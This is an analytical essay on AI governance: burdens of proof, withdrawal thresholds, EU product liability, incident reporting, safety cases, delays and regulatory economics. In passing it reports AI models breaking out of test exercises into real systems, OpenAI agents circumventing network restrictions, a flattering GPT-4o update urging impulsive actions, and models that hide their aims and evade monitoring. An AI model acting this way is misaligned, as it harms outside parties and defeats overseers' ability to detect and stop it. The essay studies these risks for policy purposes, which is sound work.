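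## Who must prove what, and who holds the evidence

The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 without publishing its evidence of danger, and Anthropic's evidence of safety came mostly from its own tests. When outsiders can't tell who is right, the result often depends on which side the law requires to prove its case.

The burden of proof is on the developer before approval and usually on the challenger after release. Suppose the only study of the medicines assistant followed 40 patients on six drugs, too few patients to show whether its advice is harmful. A reviewer would refuse to approve the assistant on this evidence, but if it were already on sale, a court with the same evidence would let sales continue.

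### How likely danger must be before withdrawal

Leaving a dangerous system in use can be much worse than withdrawing a safe one, so it may be a mistake to wait until danger is more likely than not. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *F* the cost of withdrawing it if it is safe, and *M* the cost of leaving it in use if it is dangerous. Withdrawing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving it in use has an expected cost of *pM*. Withdrawal is therefore the cheaper choice when

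*p > F / (F + M)*.

Suppose withdrawing a safe assistant would cost $50 million and leaving a dangerous one in use would cost $950 million. Withdrawal then has the lower expected cost if the probability that the assistant is dangerous is above 50/(50 + 950), or 5 per cent. If each mistake would cost $500 million, the threshold is 50 per cent.

A milder remedy is justified at a lower chance of danger. Suppose the company could stop the assistant from answering patients who take five or more drugs. This would prevent nearly all the harm and cost only $5 million if it proved unnecessary, so it would be worth doing once the chance of danger passed about 0.5 per cent. An authority that can only ban a product should therefore wait for more evidence than one that can restrict it.

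Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, a standard that treats a mistake against either side as equally bad. This makes sense in a dispute over money, where a dollar wrongly taken from one side matters about as much as a dollar wrongly denied to the other. Criminal courts set a much higher threshold. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which implies convicting only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

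Courts seldom set the standard of proof as low as 5 per cent, partly because many of the losing companies would have done nothing wrong. If 100 systems each have a 6 per cent chance of being dangerous, a court applying this standard would withdraw all of them, even though about 94 are safe. With the first set of costs, withdrawing them all still costs less than leaving them all in use ($4.7 billion against $5.7 billion). But a judge has to justify the decision to each company separately. Judges also have no reliable way to measure *F* and *M*, and a competitor could probably find enough evidence to raise a 5 per cent suspicion about almost any AI product.

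Judges come closest to this rule when deciding whether to grant a temporary order. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), the appeals court judge Richard Posner set out essentially the same formula for that decision. But in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a challenger must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

A legislature can get round this by changing what the challenger has to prove. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), an appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol under a law against fuel additives that "endanger" public health. The court accepted that a small chance of a great harm can count as endangering people. Under a similar AI law, an agency might only have to prove that a model probably carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster, not that disaster will probably happen.

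### Why outsiders struggle to prove a defect

Liability law assumes that products are fairly stable and that causes can be traced. Tran argues that AI systems meet neither assumption, which puts claimants at a lasting disadvantage. The same model can behave well in one test and badly in the next. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise once would have had a 79 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would have needed 13 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault.

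An outsider who catches a dangerous answer still has to show that it was more than a rare accident, perhaps after the company has replaced the model. The developer usually holds the records that could settle the question. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. In August, staff gathering files for an outside evaluator came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no other cases as serious.

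No outsider could have done that search. But Anthropic had all the records and still took seven months to notice the fourth case, so a court order to hand over evidence of break-ins might not have produced it either. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives another example, in which Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous uses, had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. Insiders can sometimes supply missing records, but only if somebody inside knows there is a problem.

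Even clear evidence of a defect may not show that it harmed a particular person. The patient might have misread the advice, ignored it, or fallen ill anyway. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 patients on six drugs would normally go to hospital each year, and that 30 do so when they use the medicines assistant. The assistant has caused ten of these admissions, but nobody can tell which ten. Each of the 30 patients can show only a one in three chance that the assistant caused their admission, so all of them would lose if they had to prove causation on the balance of probabilities.

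The chain is longer if the assistant runs on another company's model. Tran gives the example of a South-East Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. The firm's responsibility for bad advice may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on its own risks and has seen much more than an ordinary outsider would. For one review, METR (2025) received an unredacted report, a draft of the company's internal criticism of it, written answers and interviews with key employees. Even with this kind of access, METR did not always agree with Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic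 risk from AI automating research was very low.

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published by METR on 20 October, assessed that claim. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. They had also seen examples, missing from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to them than it would to an outsider.

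This review suggests that Anthropic would fail if it had to prove to a high standard that its models were safe. A critic who had to prove them dangerous would also fail, since METR thought the risk was probably low.

For the October review, METR had only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. A second pair of reviews, published in November, drew on far more of the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

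The extra access did not settle the matter. METR's reviewers explain in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the private evidence had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on hidden evidence, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

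METR also has no power to act on what it finds. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop a company. A regulator or court with access to the same private evidence could act on it, but would still have to decide what to do when experts disagree about what the evidence means.

### Europe's new product liability rules

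The EU has tried to help claimants by making companies disclose evidence and letting courts presume some of what a claimant would otherwise have to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

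A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. The patient on six drugs might use the record of the conversation and a doctor's letter to obtain the company's test results for similar patients. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. Article 10 sets out when the court must presume that part of the claimant's case is true unless the company proves otherwise.

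| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
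| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, but the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption will probably matter more in Germany than in Ireland. German courts normally require a claimant to convince the judge almost completely, so having to show only that a defect is likely is a real help. Irish courts already require only that a claim be more likely true than not, so the presumption may change little. The presumption about typical harm could help the 30 patients in hospital, though the company might rebut it by showing that two thirds of them would have been there anyway. The presumption about safety rules will be weaker until the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems apply.

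EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that go on the market after that date. An older AI system could still come under the new rules if its maker later modifies it substantially. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there normally cannot use the directive to sue another private party until it becomes national law. Judges there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive, but only as far as the wording of that law allows.

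The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover a person who loses only money or a job opportunity because of a biased hiring system. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped in such cases by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The existing directive also provides only compensation, so a patient who wins cannot use it to have the assistant taken off the market.

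### Incident reports

Incident reporting duties get evidence to an authority without anyone having to sue. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most powerful models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers of high-risk systems will generally have 15 days to report, or ten if someone has died, but this duty will have little effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply.

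These reports may not help an injured person, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. An Illinois bill, SB 3261, would set up a system to inform the public as well as legislators, but only about incidents that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people (Fortune, 2026).

A reporting deadline also does little if the company fails to recognise an incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how AI agents got round network restrictions at OpenAI between May and July 2026 and broke into parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a company little reason to investigate strange traffic quickly. A law could also require regular audits, or start the deadline when staff first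 see signs of a possible incident.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to explain how its test results support that conclusion. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

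The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims, so a reviewer such as METR can dispute them one at a time. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Another is that, even if it had gone unnoticed, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

It also shows where two layers of protection might fail together. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is misaligned, and monitoring would miss 20 per cent of misaligned models. If the two layers fail independently, the chance of an undetected misaligned model is 2 per cent. But a model that can hide its aims during testing may also be good at evading monitoring. If monitoring would miss 80 per cent of such models, the chance rises to 8 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent threshold in the earlier example. Anthropic lists as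 a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

A company can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed it was safe anyway. One safeguard is to make the company state in advance what would prove it wrong, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend. For example, the medicines assistant's maker could promise to withdraw it from patients on five or more drugs if more than one in 10,000 answers to them proved dangerous. An outsider would then only have to show that the rate was above that limit.

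### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed a law that would put the burden of proof on the government. In June 2026 the company wanted governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments, according to The Next Web. Its confidential draft of a federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October, contained a narrow version of that power.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case in federal court. Independent evaluators, whom developers could pay, would have 72 hours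 to report an imminent risk to the department.

The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. In terms of the withdrawal rule, the court would have to count *F* but could ignore *M*. If it ignored *M*, the threshold would be 100 per cent and the court would never block anything. A judge would presumably give some weight to the danger, since the department must prove it, but the wording still favours the developer.

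The requirement that the risk be imminent may be a bigger obstacle. Someone who uses a model to design a biological weapon might need months to make it, and the danger might not look imminent until the model had already given all the help it could.

Safety advocates also considered the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic's evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would override some state laws on AI safety, and Hashim reads it as stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

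Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when needed. The risk thresholds came from California law, and Cimino accepted that it was probably time to revisit them. He said Anthropic would also rewrite the part on state laws to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

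Cimino compared the proposed court process to emergency powers over dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz answered that workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that mistakes with advanced AI may be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz would have the government take a model down first, then let the developer quickly challenge the decision in court. Anthropic's worry about abuse is understandable after the Fable 5 suspension, but a short temporary order with a prompt hearing would address much of it.

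The department might also have little evidence. Mowshowitz expects the government's only source of information inside the company to be the evaluator that the developer chooses. Yet the draft would require the department to build a detailed case about the model, separate from the evaluator's findings, when the developer holds the test results and logs.

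## How fast harm arrives and how fast each challenge works

Gathering evidence and arguing over it takes time, and a system already on sale usually stays in use until somebody rules on the challenge. The damage done during the wait depends on how long the process lasts and whether the harm grows in the meantime.

### Adding up the delay

A challenge can protect people only after somebody detects the harm, an authority or the company decides what to do, and somebody carries out the decision. Suppose the medicines assistant gives dangerous answers from the day it goes on sale. The pharmacist notices after four months, a regulator takes seven months to order a fix, and the company takes one month to install it. The total delay, *T*, is 12 months.

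If the assistant does a steady amount of harm, *h*, each month, the loss over *T* months is *hT*. At $2 million a month for 12 months, the loss is $24 million.

The harm may also grow, for example because more hospitals buy the assistant. If it starts at *h* a month and grows continuously at a rate *g*, the loss is

*(h/g)(eᵍᵀ − 1)*.

If the monthly harm starts at $2 million and doubles every three months, *g* is about 0.23 and the loss over 12 months is about $130 million. More than half of it falls in the last three months. Cutting the delay to six months would halve the steady loss, to $12 million, but would reduce the growing loss by 80 per cent, to $26 million. The company eventually runs out of new hospitals, so the formula exaggerates the loss over long periods.

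A month saved at any stage is worth the same, so it makes sense to shorten whichever stage is cheapest to shorten. A temporary restriction can help even if no stage gets shorter. If the company stopped answering patients on five or more drugs as soon as the pharmacist raised the alarm, and this prevented 90 per cent of the harm from then on, the steady loss would fall from $24 million to $9.6 million.

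### How long the procedures take

| Procedure | Deadline | Time in practice | Product in use meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval of a drug with a new active ingredient | Target of ten months after a 60-day check | Years, including the trials | No |
| US voluntary review of AI models | Up to 30 days | 12 days from GPT-5.6's limited release to reported clearance | Only by selected partners |
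| European patent opposition | Nine months from grant to file | 19.1 months for a standard case, before any appeal | Yes |
| US inter partes review | One year from the start of the trial, or 18 months with good reason | About 18 months from filing | Yes |
| FDA citizen petition | 180 days, but a tentative response is enough | 2.85 years on average for decided petitions from outside the industry | Usually |
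| NHTSA defect petition | 120 days | 339 days on average in one audit | Yes |
| Qui tam suit | 60 days of secrecy, which a court can extend | Median of 38 months if the government joined | Yes, and possibly afterwards |
| NHTSA investigation and recall | Five working days for a carmaker to report a known defect | 28 months for Tesla's Autopilot | Yes |
| Order under Article 79 of the EU's AI Act | At most 15 working days for the company to act | No announced order yet | Yes, until the company acts |
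| California permit restriction | None | Two days for Waymo's freeway ban | Yes, until the restriction |
| US export-control letter | Takes effect at once | Under five hours from letter to shutdown for Fable 5 | Yes, until the shutdown |

These times aren't strictly comparable. The figures for patents, petitions and qui tam suits start from the filing date, so they leave out the time it took to discover the problem. The Waymo and Fable 5 figures each come from a single case, and an authority that acted quickly once may not act as fast next time.

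Even so, most of the delay in the slow procedures seems to come from deciding. NHTSA's investigation, for example, took up 26 of the 28 months before Tesla's Autopilot recall. In the two fastest cases, the authority could withdraw the company's permission to operate or supply its product, and the company controlled every copy.

### Harms that build up slowly

Some AI harms take years to recognise, because each decision looks ordinary until somebody compares thousands of them. In 2013, the Dutch tax administration began using a model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. The model treated an applicant's nationality as a sign of risk. The administration stopped using nationality this way in 2018. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined it €2.75 million for this use of nationality and related practices.

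The harm could begin with the first unfair check, but the correction came about five years later and the penalty about eight. A family could see that officials were demanding money back, but not how the model had treated everyone else. Many families fell deep into debt during the wider benefits scandal, though harsh repayment rules and officials' suspicions also caused much of the damage. The tax administration could quickly remove nationality from the model once it decided to, but it could not easily undo years of debt.

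Emotional dependence also builds gradually. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Some users had become so attached to the old model that they protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In October 2025, the company estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people.

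Attachment to an AI product is not always harmful, and nobody can say exactly when it becomes harmful. Withdrawing a product can also hurt people who rely on it, as Italy's ban on Replika did, so a regulator might do better to order warnings and a few weeks' notice than an overnight shutdown.

### Harms that arrive within days

The overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 caused problems much faster. OpenAI found that the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

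The company began restoring the old version three days after releasing the update. The next day, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day. The harm therefore began within hours or days of the release, and the company corrected it in about four days. Of the outside procedures in the table, only an emergency order might have helped.

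OpenAI could bring back the old model, but a user who had quit a job or stopped taking medicine with the updated model's encouragement might have had a harder time recovering. If one in a million weekly users did something similar, 500 people would have been affected.

Sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, spread quickly and did lasting damage. In late December 2025, users of the social network X gained an easy way to edit other people's photos with Grok. Within days, many were using it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photos without their consent. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026, and on 14 January it announced stronger restrictions on editing pictures of real people.

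The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample and counted pictures of people in swimwear, so the images in the total vary widely in seriousness. The estimate averages more than 270,000 images a day. If the rate was steady, acting after two days instead of 11 would have prevented nearly 2.5 million images.

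Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation two days later. Both acted quickly compared with the times in the table, but most of the images in the estimate had already been made by then. Unlike the harm from the GPT-4o update, this harm continued after the company changed the product, because people could keep and repost the pictures. Faster takedowns could limit their spread, but no one could be sure of deleting every copy.

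### When the model changes before the ruling

A long proceeding may also finish after the company has replaced the model. METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, the horizon of the best models grows about 1.2-fold during a 30-day review, tenfold in a year and 32-fold in 18 months, roughly the length of an inter partes review.

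The doubling time seems fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent change either way would put growth over a year between about eight-fold and 13-fold.

A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon is hard to interpret, and it does not necessarily make the model ten times as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

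The tasks are also tidier than most real work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI's models managed and 41 times those Google's models managed. Naam also found that the task length for OpenAI's models had grown much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would suggest.

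Naam's comparison is a good reason not to apply the 32-fold figure to every kind of work. But a proceeding can become outdated even if progress is much slower than METR estimates. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.6 in June, so a standard European-style opposition to the first would probably outlast several newer models. The same delay is only about 8 per cent of a patent's maximum life, whereas GPT-4o was replaced as ChatGPT's main model after about 15 months.

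Reviewers before release have the same problem over a shorter period. METR says that one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, which is a quarter to a half of a 30-day review. That evaluation tests only one kind of ability. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies publish how long their systems take to build and to check. If a company releases a model every four months and a single team needs six months to review each one, then after two years the company will have released six models and the team will have reviewed four.

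One response is to make some decisions in advance. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts rules that make banks hold larger reserves as risks build up. For AI that companies use internally, Mehta would tighten safeguards as capabilities rise, measuring the rise over weeks or a few quarters. A dangerous result above a preset threshold would trigger stricter controls immediately, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices move past a fixed limit. This could remove most of the decision delay, but only for dangers someone had thought to measure, and a badly chosen threshold would stop safe models too.

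### What a ruling on an old model is still worth

Suppose a tribunal takes 18 months to find the medicines assistant dangerous, but the company replaced it after 12. If the new version is safe, withdrawing the old one prevents no further harm. If the new version has the same flaw and would have stayed in use for 12 months after the ruling, an order that covers both versions prevents $24 million of harm at the steady rate of $2 million a month. If there is an even chance that the flaw carried over, the order prevents $12 million of harm on average.

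Such an order has to cover the flaw as well as the version, because the company could escape an order that named only the original version by changing the model's name. The tribunal could require the company to show that every later version passes the same test with patients on six drugs. An agency could also close the case without deciding anything, as the FDA can when later events have made a petition moot.

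A late ruling can still establish who should pay. A patient who went to hospital in the second month has the same injury even if the company has since replaced the assistant, and a relator can still recover money that the government lost. The prospect of paying may make a company more careful with its next model, although a start-up will worry less about a payment four years away than about one due next month.

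Old models also stay in use. Hospitals may keep an earlier version because they have tested it, and people can run an open-weight model for as long as they like. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was nearly two years old when users reposted it. A ruling on an old open-weight model could at least keep it out of commercial products.

### Harm before release

The delay formulas count from when harm begins, which can be before the public has access to a model. The four break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic found in its records all happened during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), three of them happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the models had to hack into a practice target to find hidden data. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the exercise connected to the internet. Anthropic says in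 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had deliberately switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for these tests.

The earliest of those three incidents took place in April, as Willison notes, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. A fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic. The company released that model in February, so approval at launch would have come after the break-in. One of the other incidents involved a research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release, so a reviewer who saw only products awaiting launch would never have examined it.

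Procedures that start after release have a similar gap. A regulator can't recall a model that hasn't been released, and outsiders can't petition about a test they haven't heard of. An organisation that is broken into could sue for damages, but it first has to learn whose model was responsible. Mehta points out that internal systems are among the least regulated.

Drug law deals with this by controlling tests on people as well as sales. A government could require an AI developer to get its test environment checked before running a model that has hacking abilities and no safeguards. The analogy is imperfect because Anthropic runs far too many tests for anyone to approve each one. A reviewer could instead approve the environment once and inspect it again after changes.

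That might have caught the mistaken internet connection, but it would not have prevented the separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where testers had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Tests like that also need someone who watches the model and can stop it quickly.

### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers work such as training and testing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news site article, explains the steps. Monitoring software sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the system checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, comes from stored copies of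 earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, it blocks output from all the jobs it covers until it is working again.

Carrying out a decision can therefore take almost no time when a company controls the computers and has prepared for an emergency. Detecting the problem and deciding what to do take longer. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training or test. If each step takes the full 30 minutes, the 35 seconds make up about 1 per cent of the total.

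Even that hour starts only when the software detects a problem. A faster switch would not have stopped OpenAI's escaped agents in the weeks before its July audit, because nobody knew to use it.

Stopping a research job by mistake wastes some computing time, while suddenly stopping a public model could interrupt work at a hospital that uses it. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down its public services. A government that wanted to stop a public model equally fast would need legal authority to give the order, someone on duty to decide, and a tested way to reach the company at night.

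## Choosing the mix of approval, withdrawal and liability

The faster a government can withdraw a dangerous system, the less sure it needs to be before release. Suppose the medicines assistant will be obsolete in 12 months. If it is good, it brings society $10 million of benefit a month, or $120 million in all. If it is bad, it costs society $30 million a month until somebody withdraws it after *k* months. Let *q* be the chance that it is good. Releasing it is worthwhile if 120*q* is greater than 30*k*(1 − *q*), which means

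*q > 30k / (120 + 30k)*.

A bad system might also do damage that withdrawal cannot undo, such as leaking every patient's records. The last column of the table adds an irreversible loss of $600 million in the bad case.

| Time to withdraw a bad system | Chance of being good needed for release | With an irreversible loss of $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 84% |
| 6 months | 60% | 87% |
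| 12 months | 75% | 89% |

Cutting the delay from 12 months to one lowers the threshold by 55 percentage points without the irreversible loss, but by only five points with it, because most of the damage then happens however quickly the authority acts.

Testing can also change *q* before anyone decides, but quick withdrawal can make a test unnecessary. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to be good or bad, and a test that takes three months and costs $5 million would show which it is. Testing first is worth $40 million on average after the cost of the test, because a good assistant would then have only nine months of use left. Releasing at once is worth $45 million on average if the authority can withdraw a bad assistant after one month, but loses $30 million on average if withdrawal takes six months.

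### Three thresholds

Real tests seldom fully reveal whether a product is good, so a regulator has to decide when to stop testing. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model this decision together with the decision to withdraw a product after release. Before release, testing costs money but harms nobody. After release, ordinary use provides evidence for free, perhaps at a different speed, but a bad product does harm while that evidence comes in. The regulator becomes more or less confident that the product is good as evidence arrives.

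The best policy has three thresholds. The regulator abandons an unreleased product if confidence falls to the rejection threshold and releases it if confidence rises to the adoption threshold. Once the product is on sale, the regulator removes it if confidence falls to the withdrawal threshold, which lies between the other two. As an invented example, the thresholds might be 20 per cent for rejection, 45 per cent for withdrawal and 80 per cent for adoption. At 60 per cent confidence, the regulator would keep testing an unreleased product but leave a released one in use.

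This apparent inconsistency arises because the regulator can learn more before release without exposing the public, whereas after release its only alternative to leaving the product in use is to withdraw it. In the model, withdrawal is permanent and ends all chance of discovering that the product was good. The regulator should therefore tolerate some expected harm while it learns. The assistant's average monthly benefit falls to zero at 75 per cent confidence, but the regulator should withdraw it only at some lower level of confidence.

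A provider can take a hosted model offline, test it and bring it back, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A regulator that can order this has less reason to let a system stay in use if it would not have approved its release, so the gap between the adoption and withdrawal thresholds should probably be narrower for hosted models. The assumption that withdrawal stops the harm does not hold for open-weight models.

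### Why liability and withdrawal orders affect testing differently

The firm in this model earns the same whether its product is good or bad, because customers cannot tell the difference. Without regulation, it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. A regulator could order withdrawal when confidence in the product falls too low, or the law could make the firm pay for each month that a bad product stays on sale. The law can set the payment so that the firm withdraws exactly when the regulator would have ordered it to.

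The two methods then work identically after release, but they give the developer different reasons to test beforehand. Suppose the medicines assistant earns its developer $6 million a month, and a bad version comes off the market after two months under either method. With a withdrawal order, the developer earns $72 million over twelve months if the assistant is good and $12 million if it is bad, an average of $42 million at even odds. Under liability, it must also pay $20 million for each month a bad version is on sale, so it loses $28 million in the bad case and its average falls to $22 million. A developer that had to spend $30 million on testing before release would go ahead if it faced only withdrawal, but would give up under liability.

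Liability makes a firm give up on a doubtful product sooner. Whether that is good depends on how much of a good product's benefit the firm captures. A firm that captures nearly all of it, and pays nothing if the product is bad, will keep testing a doubtful product after it would be better for society to stop, in the hope of a lucky run of results. Liability discourages this. A firm that captures little of the benefit already gives up too early, and liability makes it give up even earlier.

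Henry and colleagues conclude that the best mix depends on how much of the benefit the firm captures. If the firm captures all of it, making the firm pay for all the harm is enough. If a small part of the benefit goes to other people, the regulator should set the approval and withdrawal thresholds at their ideal levels and use some liability to discourage excessive testing. If a large part goes to others, the law should drop liability, and the regulator should lower both thresholds so that the firm has enough reason to continue.

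A developer that sells the medicines assistant to hospitals captures much of its value, but one that gives away an open-weight model captures very little, so the result implies the most lenient treatment for the systems that are hardest to withdraw. Such leniency is safe only if withdrawal ends the harm. A government could instead pay for part of the testing, which would encourage the developer without lowering the threshold. Henry and colleagues accept that unlimited testing subsidies would achieve the best outcome, but point out that somebody has to finance them.

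They also see leniency in how governments regulate aircraft. American officials certified the Boeing 737 MAX 394 days after its first flight, after delegating much of the work to industry. Two of these planes later crashed. The example shows that regulators can be lenient, but the crashes make it poor evidence in favor of leniency.

Liability makes a firm more careful only if the firm expects to pay, and Shavell's factors give reason to doubt that it would for the largest AI harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes that the law require leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. The insurer would have its own money at stake and could demand safeguards as a condition of cover. But insurance can also make a developer less careful, because somebody else pays for an accident. Trout, who works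 for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks the benefit would outweigh this danger only if lawmakers designed the requirement carefully.

### When a regulator should promise not to reopen a decision

A power to reverse an approval can discourage a useful project from starting. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study projects that are costly to undo and whose effects become clear only after they start. Company mergers are their main example. If a project looks beneficial on average, a regulator should never block it at the start. If it looks harmful on average, the regulator should still allow it when undoing it is cheap enough, because it might turn out well.

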